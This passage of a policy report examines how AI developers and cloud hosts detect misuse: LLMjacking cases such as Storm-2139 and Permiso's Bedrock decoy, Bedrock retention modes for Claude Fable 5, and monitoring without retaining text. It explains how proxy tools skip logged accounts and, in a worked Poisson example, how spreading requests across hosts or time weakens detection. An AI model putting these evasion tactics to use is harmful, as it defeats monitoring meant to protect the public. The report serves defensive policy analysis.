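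Application makers can object on privacy grounds. Someone who asks a health application about a symptom has chosen to trust that application, and may not know which company's model it uses. Developers' identity checks already worry some of their direct customers. When Anthropic announced that it would ask for a passport or driving licence before allowing certain uses of Claude, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported concern about where the data would go, despite the company's assurances. Extending such checks to the users of every application would mean collecting identity documents from far more people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

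A pseudonymous code avoids most of this, but it still lets the developer link months of one person's questions, and people often reveal who they are in what they ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that stored logs help developers find patterns that immediate checks miss, but that comprehensive logging also keeps conversations users may not want retained.

Cost is a weaker objection to codes, which are only a short piece of text, but even a small field can affect the bill. In *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant complained that sending OpenAI's older `user` field could lose an application its caching discount. OpenAI can charge less when many requests begin with the same text, because it can reuse the computation, but this works best when those requests go to the same machines. The developer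 worried that labelling each user separately would interfere with this. Another participant said the field could improve caching in some cases. The complaint may be out of date, because OpenAI now describes the `user` field as deprecated for image requests and replaced by safety identifiers.

Identity checks cost much more. The application has to pay for them, handle appeals from people who fail them, and lose some customers who leave when asked for a document. It may also have to stop offering free trials without a login. A model developer can absorb these costs more easily than a small company, but it would have to check the users of thousands of applications it has no direct relationship with.

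Commercial secrecy may be the hardest objection to answer. A full set of Anthropic's user profiles would show how quickly an application was growing, in which countries, and which companies were buying resold access. Anthropic also sells its own coding tools and products for financial firms, so some applications would be giving this information to a competitor. A contract could limit its use to detecting abuse, but the application could do little to check that the developer complied. Codes reveal less, though the developer could still use them to estimate how many people use the product.

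These objections are strong enough to rule out a general duty on developers to identify every end user, but they are much weaker against requiring applications to send a stable code for each user, at least for models that could help with biological weapons or serious hacking. The code costs little, doesn't reveal the application's customer list, and protects other users from losing access because of one person. Developers could reserve identity checks for people who want the most dangerous capabilities.

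Neither measure would have done much about the proxy services or keanu's chatbot, because their operators controlled any information they passed on. A developer can do more against them by checking the companies and individuals it gives API keys to, looking for payment details and timing that connect their accounts, and finding out whether they resell access. The developer has a contract with these customers and can end it. But checking customers at sign-up does little to stop a thief who uses an honest customer's account.

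## Stolen accounts on models hosted by Microsoft and Amazon

Someone who steals a company's cloud key can send requests to an AI model in that company's name, and the company gets the bill. The thief can use the model directly or resell the access. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the security firm Sysdig says it coined the term "LLMjacking" for this in May 2024. LLM stands for large language model, the type of model behind Claude and ChatGPT.

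Someone who steals a customer's account passes any identity check that the customer passed. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud through its Azure OpenAI Service, which accepts only customers who meet its eligibility criteria and give accurate names and contact details. But the service can identify a customer by an API key, a random string of 52 characters, and it treats anyone who has the key as that customer. Amazon Bedrock customers fill in a form only once, giving their organisation's name, its website and their reason for wanting a model, so a thief can request more models using the victim's answers.

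The host therefore has to notice when a genuine account starts to behave differently, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for monitoring use over time. A regional head of the security company Fortinet says in Computertrends' *Novým atraktivním cílem hackerů je výpočetní výkon umělé inteligence* that detection depends on thorough logs and context, because the stolen credentials are valid and the cloud service is legitimate.

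### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key but soon found more stolen keys on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account.

Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and sold access to OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images.

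The group ran a proxy server that forwarded each user's request to Microsoft with a stolen key. Microsoft could therefore see the prompt and the name of the customer whose key had been stolen, but it had no direct connection to the user's computer. The proxy recorded prompts and saved the images to a computer in Virginia. The group's records were probably the best evidence of which user had asked for what.

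As the host, Microsoft had access to prompts and outputs. It stored them for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring, except for customers it had allowed to turn that monitoring off. Like OpenAI's, Microsoft's monitoring combined classifiers, a search for repeated abuse and staff review.

Microsoft doesn't say which of these steps, if any, first alerted it in July, but it does say it discovered the prohibited images before the theft. Three of the users it later traced had also used stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules, so a content classifier would have had nothing to flag. Microsoft described them as "newly discovered" in February 2025, seven months after the first alert.

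Investigators traced many of the images to Microsoft's service through Content Credentials, a label Microsoft attaches to each image file to show its origin. The group's software could remove the label, so an image without it could still have come from the service.

Microsoft got much of its information about the people involved by going to court. It sued ten unnamed defendants on 19 December 2024, the date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote for Microsoft that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about who was behind the scheme and how they made money.

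After the case became public in January 2025, members of the group speculated about one another's names in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame other members, and one message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft has not confirmed. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

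Through the lawsuit, Microsoft obtained names and took a website from the group, but it had already stopped much of the abuse before suing. Microsoft says in its complaint that replacing the customers' keys prevented the group from using them beyond September 2024. It also alleges that some activity continued until at least January 2025, so replacing those keys did not end the scheme.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases, claims that the company's court action against Storm-2139 "severed the group's revenue streams". The list mentions no judgment or arrests in this case, although it reports prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria for two others. The claims about Storm-2139 remain one party's allegations. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, Microsoft kept the prompts and images out of its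 filings to avoid spreading them. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check the company's claim that the group made thousands of harmful images.

Microsoft also found a version of the proxy built for Google's cloud, with what looked like stolen Google keys, and other versions that worked with several companies' AI services. Azure's logs would not have contained traffic to other companies' services, so only those hosts could check how much of it there was.

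### Permiso's decoy account

Permiso, a cloud security company, first saw thieves using Bedrock through a client's account in February 2024, and several more cases followed. It could not tell what the thieves wanted the models for, because none of the clients had turned on invocation logging, a Bedrock setting that saves prompts and answers for the customer.

The clients still had a record of the calls. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reproduces one from 8 July 2024. Someone using the credentials of a user called "administrator" tried to reach Claude 3 Sonnet in AWS's Paris region, and AWS refused. The record includes the time, the key, the network address and the software that sent the request. A customer could learn a good deal about a theft from thousands of these records, but not what the thief asked the model.

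Permiso set up an AWS account as a decoy, with invocation logging turned on. On 25 June 2024 it left the account's key in a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as its clients had done by accident. People tried to use the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, attempts to use Bedrock came from 12 networks. On 5 August one user's traffic rose sharply, and in two days Permiso captured more than 75,000 successful requests.

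Unlike the call records, the text showed that somebody was using the stolen account to run a role-playing chat service, where customers talked to invented characters. Almost all the conversations were sexual, and a small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children.

Permiso could not establish which service it was, even with every prompt and answer. Nearly all the requests came from one network address in Moldova, which hosted nothing public. Permiso then searched for the characters' names and found almost all of them on Chub AI, a role-playing site. It rightly called this link circumstantial, because people can create and share characters there and another service could have copied them. Permiso also could not see who was typing the messages, because they were sent through the service.

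The 75,000 requests may also be unrepresentative. Permiso found that the most popular proxy program for hijacked accounts checks whether invocation logging is on and, by default, skips the key if it is. Resellers who kept that setting would have avoided the decoy, so Permiso may have caught only the less careful ones. Microsoft's complaint links the same program to Storm-2139, which suggests that customers who log their prompts will be under-represented among the victims. The link doesn't show that the same people were involved, because the code was publicly available.

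AWS noticed the exposed key on the day Permiso published it, and sent a warning. On 1 August it put the key under a quarantine policy, which did not yet restrict Bedrock. It blocked the Bedrock activity on 6 August, about 35 hours after requests had climbed into the thousands and 42 days after the first malicious use. An ordinary customer might have ended the misuse sooner by replacing the key after the first warning, but Permiso wanted the thieves to continue. AWS told Permiso that Bedrock had worked as designed, but added Bedrock to the quarantine policy that October.

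Permiso doesn't say what prompted AWS to act on 6 August. The timing suggests the number of requests, rather than anything in them.

Anthropic had trained the model, but it received these prompts from Permiso. The two companies met on 15 August, and Permiso gave Anthropic its full logs from 5 August onwards. Permiso gave AWS the same logs after a meeting six days later, even though AWS had run the model. Anthropic replied in September that it already knew of the techniques the service had used to get around Claude's restrictions and was working on fixes.

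### The customer's logs and the host's monitoring

The table compares who had which evidence.

| Party | Storm-2139 on Azure | Permiso's decoy on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Microsoft: customer accounts, plus prompts and images where abuse monitoring was on | AWS: account details and call records; the full text later, from Permiso |
| Account owner | The companies whose keys the group stole: their bills and any logs they had turned on | Permiso: call records, prompts and answers |
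| Developer | OpenAI: Microsoft describes no part for it in the investigation | Anthropic: the logs Permiso gave it |
| Outside researcher | Nobody outside Microsoft has published the prompts or images | Permiso, because it owned the account |

Permiso could read the conversations because the stolen account was its own. An outside researcher studying another customer's stolen account would need that customer's logs, and most of Permiso's clients had no useful logs.

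A customer's logs and the host's abuse monitoring are separate systems. On Bedrock, invocation logging sends prompts to storage that the customer controls. The host's classifiers keep running if the customer turns this logging off, and the model's developer sees the logs only if the customer shares them. Whether AWS also keeps the text for its own purposes now depends on the model and the retention settings.

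How much activity customers can see by default varies between clouds. According to the security company Red Canary's guide *Cloud Service Hijacking*, last updated in 2025, AWS records the relevant calls automatically. Google Cloud always records administrative activity, but customers must turn on more detailed records. On Azure, Red Canary recommends adding a separate gateway for API requests, because customers can otherwise see very little.

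Content logging raises the usual privacy objections and can be expensive at high volumes. If a thief gets in, the security staff who investigate may have to read material like the conversations Permiso captured.

The customer and the cloud provider also each have information that the other lacks. A company that doesn't use AI models can treat any request to one as a warning sign, whereas its cloud provider might take the same request for a new project. But the provider can compare accounts. A firm in New Jersey might see only an unexplained charge, while Microsoft could see similar prompts arriving under the keys of several unrelated customers.

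Resellers of stolen access spread their traffic over several accounts, as the proxy networks that resold Claude did, which makes these comparisons harder. If the pathogen grower from the earlier example subscribed to such a service, their thirty questions might reach the model under the names of five companies, on two clouds. Each host would have only some of the questions, under the wrong names, and only the reseller could connect them all.

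### Larger bills and a resale market

When Sysdig first described LLMjacking in 2024, it estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports larger actual bills, based on findings from Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. In the cases Mandiant handled in 2026, some victims were billed over $100,000 for a single day, and a few bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

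Google also found that the work is now divided between groups that break into accounts and groups that resell the access. Jet Night, one of the resellers, offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a request, so many were probably much longer than an ordinary chat message.

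Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports an even faster case from May 2026, described by the security company CrowdStrike. A thief sent nearly 200,000 requests through one hijacked account in two minutes, before the cloud service's limits slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike thought many of the requests came from a reseller's customers. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, which a monitor can see from metadata without reading a prompt.

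Losing an account can interrupt a reseller's service, but the reseller can usually find another. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys. Other sellers promise a free replacement if a developer blocks an account they supplied, according to *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. It also reports that Google researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Google's chief threat analyst has seen marked growth in such thefts this year, according to the same summary.

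None of these figures measures how common the thefts are. Mandiant investigates incidents that somebody has noticed, and a victim is much more likely to notice a bill for $100,000 than one for $100. In several of its cases, the company had not used AI services until the thief switched them on, which ought to make the charges easier to spot. A thief is harder to catch when the customer already uses the same services heavily and the thief adds only a little. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that two billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and hosts bill for) might show up as a spike, but an attacker using far fewer could "fly under the radar".

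## Who keeps and reviews Claude Fable 5 prompts on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic had to get the decoy account's prompts from Permiso because AWS runs Claude on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. Requests and answers stay on AWS's network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Until June 2026, AWS did not store prompts or answers either. Early that month, it was still telling customers that Bedrock stored neither, that only software checked their prompts, and that no employee could read them.

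Regulated businesses and European organisations chose Bedrock partly for this reason. It also meant that nobody could review anything a classifier missed unless the customer had kept its own logs. Anthropic couldn't check for itself, even though it is legally the seller of the Claude models on Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers to accept Anthropic's commercial terms, so Anthropic has a contract with companies whose prompts it doesn't normally receive.

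### From June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and AWS offered both on Bedrock the same day. The two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. If it gets a harmful prompt about hacking, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of vetted customers.

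To use either model, a Bedrock customer had to choose a new setting, `provider_data_share`. This allowed AWS to send prompts and answers to Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". It also revised its service terms that day. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the clause in which customers instructed AWS to transfer their content and "associated metadata" to Anthropic.

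There was an exception when Fable 5 declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it. The second exchange followed the rules for Opus 4.8, so AWS did not send that answer to Anthropic. Anthropic could presumably see the prompt that had triggered the safeguards, but not Opus 4.8's answer.

Anthropic imposed the requirement under its policy on covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models substantially more capable than earlier ones, for example in software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, that also pose elevated risk if misused. Retention can last longer than 30 days if there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep the text.

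Anthropic decides which models qualify. By late November it had listed six, Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, without giving the thresholds they had crossed. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, although ARC Prize's *Results* gives it 93.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, against 90.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. Skill at puzzles is a poor guide to skill at hacking, so Anthropic may be right to treat the two models differently, but an outsider can't tell from the policy.

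Three days after Fable 5 became available on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export-control directive, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports. Opus 4.8 stayed available. AI Radar, a site that follows AWS's AI announcements, links the directive to national-security concerns about a reported jailbreak. The withdrawal shows that Anthropic could get AWS to switch the model off for everybody, even though it could not enter the accounts where the model was running.

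The model was available again by 5 July at the latest. On 1 July, Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, did not find it on Mantle, one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests). On 5 July the company could call the model there, as it describes in *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, but still had to choose `provider_data_share`.

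AWS later took over the review. On 31 July, AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, the reference page for the command that changes the setting, still listed only the old options. On 1 September, AWS announced Fable 5.1 and told customers to choose a new mode, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the text and Amazon's own staff review it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that between 21 August and 01:14 UTC on 2 September (the evening of 1 September in the United States), AWS removed the contract clause on transferring content to Anthropic. So AWS probably made the switch when it released Fable 5.1, or a few days earlier.

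ConductAtlas tells customers in its summary that they must still opt in to sharing their content with Anthropic. This looks like a misreading, because AWS rules out such sharing in its 23 November documentation and requires `aws_review` for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

AWS gave no reason for the switch when it announced Fable 5.1. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* has no entry for the switch up to 24 August, but it also has none for the introduction of `provider_data_share` in June, so we can infer little from the omission. The obvious explanation is that customers had complained loudly about sending data to Anthropic. The companies may also have planned the change from the start and needed the summer to set up a review process at AWS. Anthropic was already telling customers on its help page in June that retained data would stay in AWS, which fits the second explanation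 better.

The switch changes who would hold the questions from the pathogen grower, who split thirty between three routes. If all thirty had gone to Fable 5 in July, the terms would have allowed Anthropic to receive them all, though under three different accounts. If they had been sent since September, Anthropic would have twenty and AWS would have the ten sent through Bedrock. AWS is still better placed than it was before June, because it can reread those ten for up to 30 days.

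### The four retention modes

AWS ranks its modes from the least to the most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

In `none` mode, AWS doesn't write prompts or answers to persistent storage. In `default` mode, each model's policy applies, so AWS may keep prompts and answers to look for abuse, but it doesn't share them with the model's developer. In `aws_review` mode, the customer also allows AWS staff to read them. The `provider_data_share` mode used to allow AWS to send them to the developer, but AWS now calls it "legacy" and treats it the same as `aws_review`.

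A customer can set one mode for its whole account in each AWS region and another for a project within the account. A fifth value, `inherit`, is not part of the ranking and defers to the broader setting. For each request, AWS checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value that isn't `inherit`.

Each model's `allowed_modes` list contains the least permissive mode the model accepts and every more permissive mode. Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes, but Fable 5 accepts only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`.

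Suppose a hospital sets its account to `none` and one of its research teams has a project set to `inherit`. AWS checks the project first, finds `inherit`, and uses the account's setting, so the effective mode is `none`. The team can use Opus 4.8 because `none` is on that model's list. If the team tries Fable 5, AWS blocks the request and returns an error because `none` ranks below `aws_review`.

The team could get access to Fable 5 by changing its project's mode to `aws_review`, since AWS checks the project's mode before the account's. AWS would then keep the team's Fable 5 prompts for up to 30 days, but still nothing from Opus 4.8. The customer's mode limits what AWS may do, and what AWS does within that limit depends on the model.

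| Project | Account | Effective mode | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | `none` | `none` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
| `inherit` | `default` | `default` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
| `aws_review` | `none` | `aws_review` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Works; AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days |
| `none` | `aws_review` | `none` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Blocked |
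| `inherit` | `provider_data_share` | `provider_data_share` | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Works; AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and does not share it |

These results follow the November rules. In its June example for Opus 4.8, AWS left `none` off the list and said it kept that model's text. Under a strict reading, the hospital's team could not have used Opus 4.8 either. But AWS was also telling customers that nothing had changed for models older than Fable 5, so the June example may have been wrong.

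Projects exist only on the Mantle endpoint. A customer who uses the other endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, has to change the retention mode for the whole account in that region. In July, Classmethod found that Mantle's retention setting was separate from the one for the rest of Bedrock, so a customer could turn on retention in one place and still have Fable 5 blocked in the other.

One of Bedrock's APIs also has a `store` option. If a customer turns it off, they can't retrieve the answer later, but AWS may still keep a copy for safety review. Only `none` guarantees that AWS keeps nothing.

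An organisation's administrators can forbid every mode except `none`, or allow AWS to keep text but not to have staff read it. Either rule blocks Fable 5. Someone who steals a Bedrock key and wants to use Fable 5 in an account set to `none` needs permission to change the mode, and AWS then keeps their prompts for a month.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and Claude on other clouds

For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it after the customer has received the answers. AWS says on its abuse detection page that staff may review traffic that classifiers flag, but on its data retention page it reserves the right to review any request. In practice, staff probably review mostly flagged traffic, since they could not read everything.

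For most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and mentions no human review. Suppose its classifiers flag two of the pathogen grower's ten questions on Bedrock. If the questions went to one of those models, AWS would have only the two flagged questions. With Fable 5, it would have all ten and could see that the eight harmless-looking ones belonged to the same project. The drawback is that AWS also holds a month of text from every innocent Fable 5 customer.

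Claude customers on Google Cloud's Agent Platform must also turn on retention to use covered models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that the retained text stays in Google's cloud, but doesn't say whether Google's staff or Anthropic's may review it there. Google's practice for its own models is not a reliable guide, because Anthropic's stricter policy for covered models applies to all traffic by default. According to the September 2025 edition of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google logged only suspicious prompts, for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could examine them. Customers who paid by invoice were exempt, and others could ask to opt out.

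On Microsoft Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's services, so a customer with zero data retention needs a separate subscription for covered models. Anthropic does not promise that the retained text stays with Microsoft, and it is the data processor on Foundry, so the text probably goes to Anthropic.

AWS customers can also use Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which is easy to confuse with Bedrock. All the evidence on data handling indicates that Anthropic operates this platform. Customers set retention for each workspace, as they do on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic is the data processor and handles the retained text under the same controls as on its API. A company that wants AWS rather than Anthropic to hold its prompts therefore has to use Bedrock.

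### Customers' objections

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, criticised the June arrangement in an article for Securosis. He argued that Bedrock had been valuable as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers, and that without that neutrality it was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Anthropic would also become a sub-processor (another company that handles the customer's data). Customers would have to amend contracts, update their records and check that they still had a legal basis for each use.

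Farris also noticed that AWS told customers the data would leave AWS, while Anthropic told them it would stay there. He suggested that both could be true if the text stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. That is possible, but AWS's contract included a transfer to Anthropic, so a cautious customer had to assume that the text would leave.

InfoQ collected Reddit comments from people in regulated industries. A German practitioner called the requirement a deal breaker and expected many other German and European companies to agree. Someone at an organisation with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US law requires before a health-care organisation shares patients' data with a supplier. The organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was keeping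 the text for safety review and not to train its next model, but agreed that health and finance companies still had a compliance problem. These comments illustrate the problem but don't show how many customers had it.

Anthropic stopped receiving the text from Bedrock after the September switch, so a hospital that already has an agreement with AWS may not need another one with Anthropic.

It did less to address Farris's worry about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. He was concerned about Anthropic, but Amazon is an American company too. AWS stored no Bedrock prompts that anybody could demand before June, but it now stores 30 days of them for each customer who uses Fable 5 under the standard terms.

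European customers may also care where AWS stores the text. If a customer lets AWS send requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processes each request. When Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock, AWS offered it through routing within the United States or worldwide, so AWS could store a European company's prompts outside Europe without Anthropic's involvement.

Farris was angriest about the lack of warning. AWS introduced the setting at the same time as the models, and anyone with a suitable key could change it for a whole account. AWS recorded some of those changes under a different name from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss them. He said AWS had published instructions for turning data sharing on but had not published the rule for blocking it until after the launch. Customers still have to watch for changes, as ConductAtlas had by 2 September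 recorded 13 material changes to AWS's service terms in 115 days.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, objected for a different reason. It keeps some of its puzzles private so that developers cannot train their models on them, and it requires zero data retention from every developer whose models it tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. The retention rule was meant to make the model safer, but it also made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate. By 22 November, ARC Prize had published scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, without stating the terms under which it tested them. Anthropic had by then begun to allow some customers zero retention, which may have made the tests possible.

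Anthropic defends retention by citing attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic also says that its staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access when, for example, automated systems flag something, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic and AWS are offering zero retention for internal use until 31 December 2026 to eligible companies that can't accept these terms. This offer precedes a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers can hold the retained data themselves.

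This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Anthropic's employees will browse through customers' prompts. It doesn't answer Farris's legal point, because a government demand for data doesn't depend on a company's internal access rules. It also describes only Anthropic's reviewers, but the people who review Bedrock traffic now work for Amazon. AWS's pages on retention and abuse detection give no comparable detail about how many reviewers it has, what they can open or who checks on them.

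It is also unclear how much detection worsened when AWS took over. If AWS uses the same tools as Anthropic on the same text, it should catch most of what Anthropic would have caught within Bedrock. But AWS can't compare that text with activity on Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic loses a chance to learn about new jailbreaks from the people trying them.

### What AWS may still tell Anthropic

AWS could make up for some of this by sending Anthropic its findings without the underlying text. It's unclear from the public documents whether it does. By November AWS had removed the sentence about sharing classifier metrics from its abuse detection page. It may have stopped sharing them, or it may only have shortened the page. AWS now promises not to share the inputs and outputs it retains, but that promise doesn't cover counts of how often a classifier flagged something.

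AWS does name one signal it may send Anthropic, based on labels that some Anthropic products, such as Claude Code, add to their Bedrock requests. Under the terms that ConductAtlas recorded, AWS may tell Anthropic which labels are present so that Anthropic can measure how much use comes from each product. Anthropic might notice a sudden rise in Claude Code traffic this way, but finding misuse is not the stated purpose.

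Anthropic must also learn something about the customers who request an exemption from retention. AWS decides these requests by account and by model, in coordination with the model's developer. In October, AWS was sending customers who wanted an exemption for Claude to Anthropic, which managed eligibility. By 23 November, it was telling them to contact AWS instead. Under either arrangement, Anthropic would probably know more about a bank that requests an exemption than about an ordinary customer who is misusing the model.

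The documents don't cover the most useful signals AWS and Anthropic could send each other. They don't specify whether AWS tells Anthropic when its reviewers confirm misuse, names the customer, or passes on the jailbreak that worked. They also don't specify whether Anthropic can give AWS a description of an attack to search for, or have a single customer cut off, as it had Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone. Anthropic writes that its "enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic", even from customers with zero retention, but it doesn't explain how they work on a cloud that sends it no prompts. If AWS suspends a customer for misusing Fable 5 and doesn't tell Anthropic, that customer can open an account with Anthropic the same day, and Anthropic will have no record of the misuse.

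## Monitoring without the developer reading customer data

Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 prompts for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests. OpenAI agrees about the misuse but still offers zero data retention on its most capable models. In August and September 2026, both companies announced ways to find such misuse without letting their employees read customers' text.

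Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in.

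Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an automated attack operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so a monitor that read only one session would have missed most of the operation.

A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. How much information the system has to retain depends on what it is meant to detect.

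### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of ordinary requests and 3 per cent of the requests in an abusive campaign. A single flag is then very weak evidence of abuse. If one request in a thousand is abusive, only about three flags in a thousand are for abusive requests.

Over 400 requests, an ordinary customer gets 4 flags on average and a campaign gets 12. The host sets an alarm to go off at 9 flags. If each request has the same small chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the number of flags roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k flags, when the average is λ, is `e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!`. The chance of 9 or more flags, and so of an alarm, is about 85 per cent for the campaign and about 2 per cent for the ordinary customer.

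Now suppose the attacker splits the 400 requests evenly among four hosts that don't share data. Each host gets 100 requests, which produce an average of 3 flags for the attacker and 1 for an ordinary customer. An alarm set at 9 flags would rarely go off, so each host lowers its threshold to 5. Each host has about an 18 per cent chance of catching the campaign, and the chance that at least one of the four catches it is 1 − 0.815⁴, or about 56 per cent. An ordinary customer who splits their requests in the same way has about a 1.5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm at one or more hosts.

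| Arrangement | Average flags, ordinary customer | Average flags, campaign | Alarm | Campaigns caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host, 400 requests | 4 | 12 | 9 flags | 85% | 2% |
| Four hosts, 100 requests each | 1 per host | 3 per host | 5 flags at any host | 56% | 1.5% |
| Four hosts, more sensitive alarm | 1 per host | 3 per host | 4 flags at any host | 82% | 7% |

The four hosts can recover most of the lost detection by lowering the alarm threshold to 4, but they then get about five times as many false alarms.

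Spreading the requests over time has a similar effect. If the attacker sends the 400 requests over four months and the host keeps only 30 days of data, the host has about 100 of them at any moment.

Real traffic would break these assumptions. Flags tend to cluster, and a vaccine laboratory might set off a biology classifier 3 per cent of the time all year and so look exactly like the campaign. The attacker might also send most of the requests to one host, which would usually make the campaign easier to catch there.

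Even a 2 per cent false alarm rate matters, because most customers are innocent. If a host has 10,000 customers and ten of them are running campaigns, it will catch about eight of the ten and get about 213 false alarms. Cutting off every flagged customer would punish roughly 25 innocent customers for each guilty one, so someone has to investigate the alarms first.

To run this alarm, however, the host needs only a count of each customer's flags, not anyone's text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero retention. The four hosts could get back to 85 per cent by adding up their counts, if they knew that the four accounts belonged to the same person. The remaining reasons to store text are to find patterns among requests that no classifier flagged, as in Houze's example, and to check whether an alarm is real.

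### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 for business customers who use its API with zero data retention. The consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* and gives 22 September as the start of a phased rollout.

The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. When somebody sends a request, OpenAI's model answers it and the usual automated checks run. If a classifier flags the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

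Customers can add their own encryption keys. Convective reports that OpenAI then can't decrypt a record with its key alone, so a customer could presumably stop the analysis by withdrawing its own key.

OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer's own staff investigate using the records in their storage. If they think OpenAI has made a mistake, they can include some of the text in an appeal.

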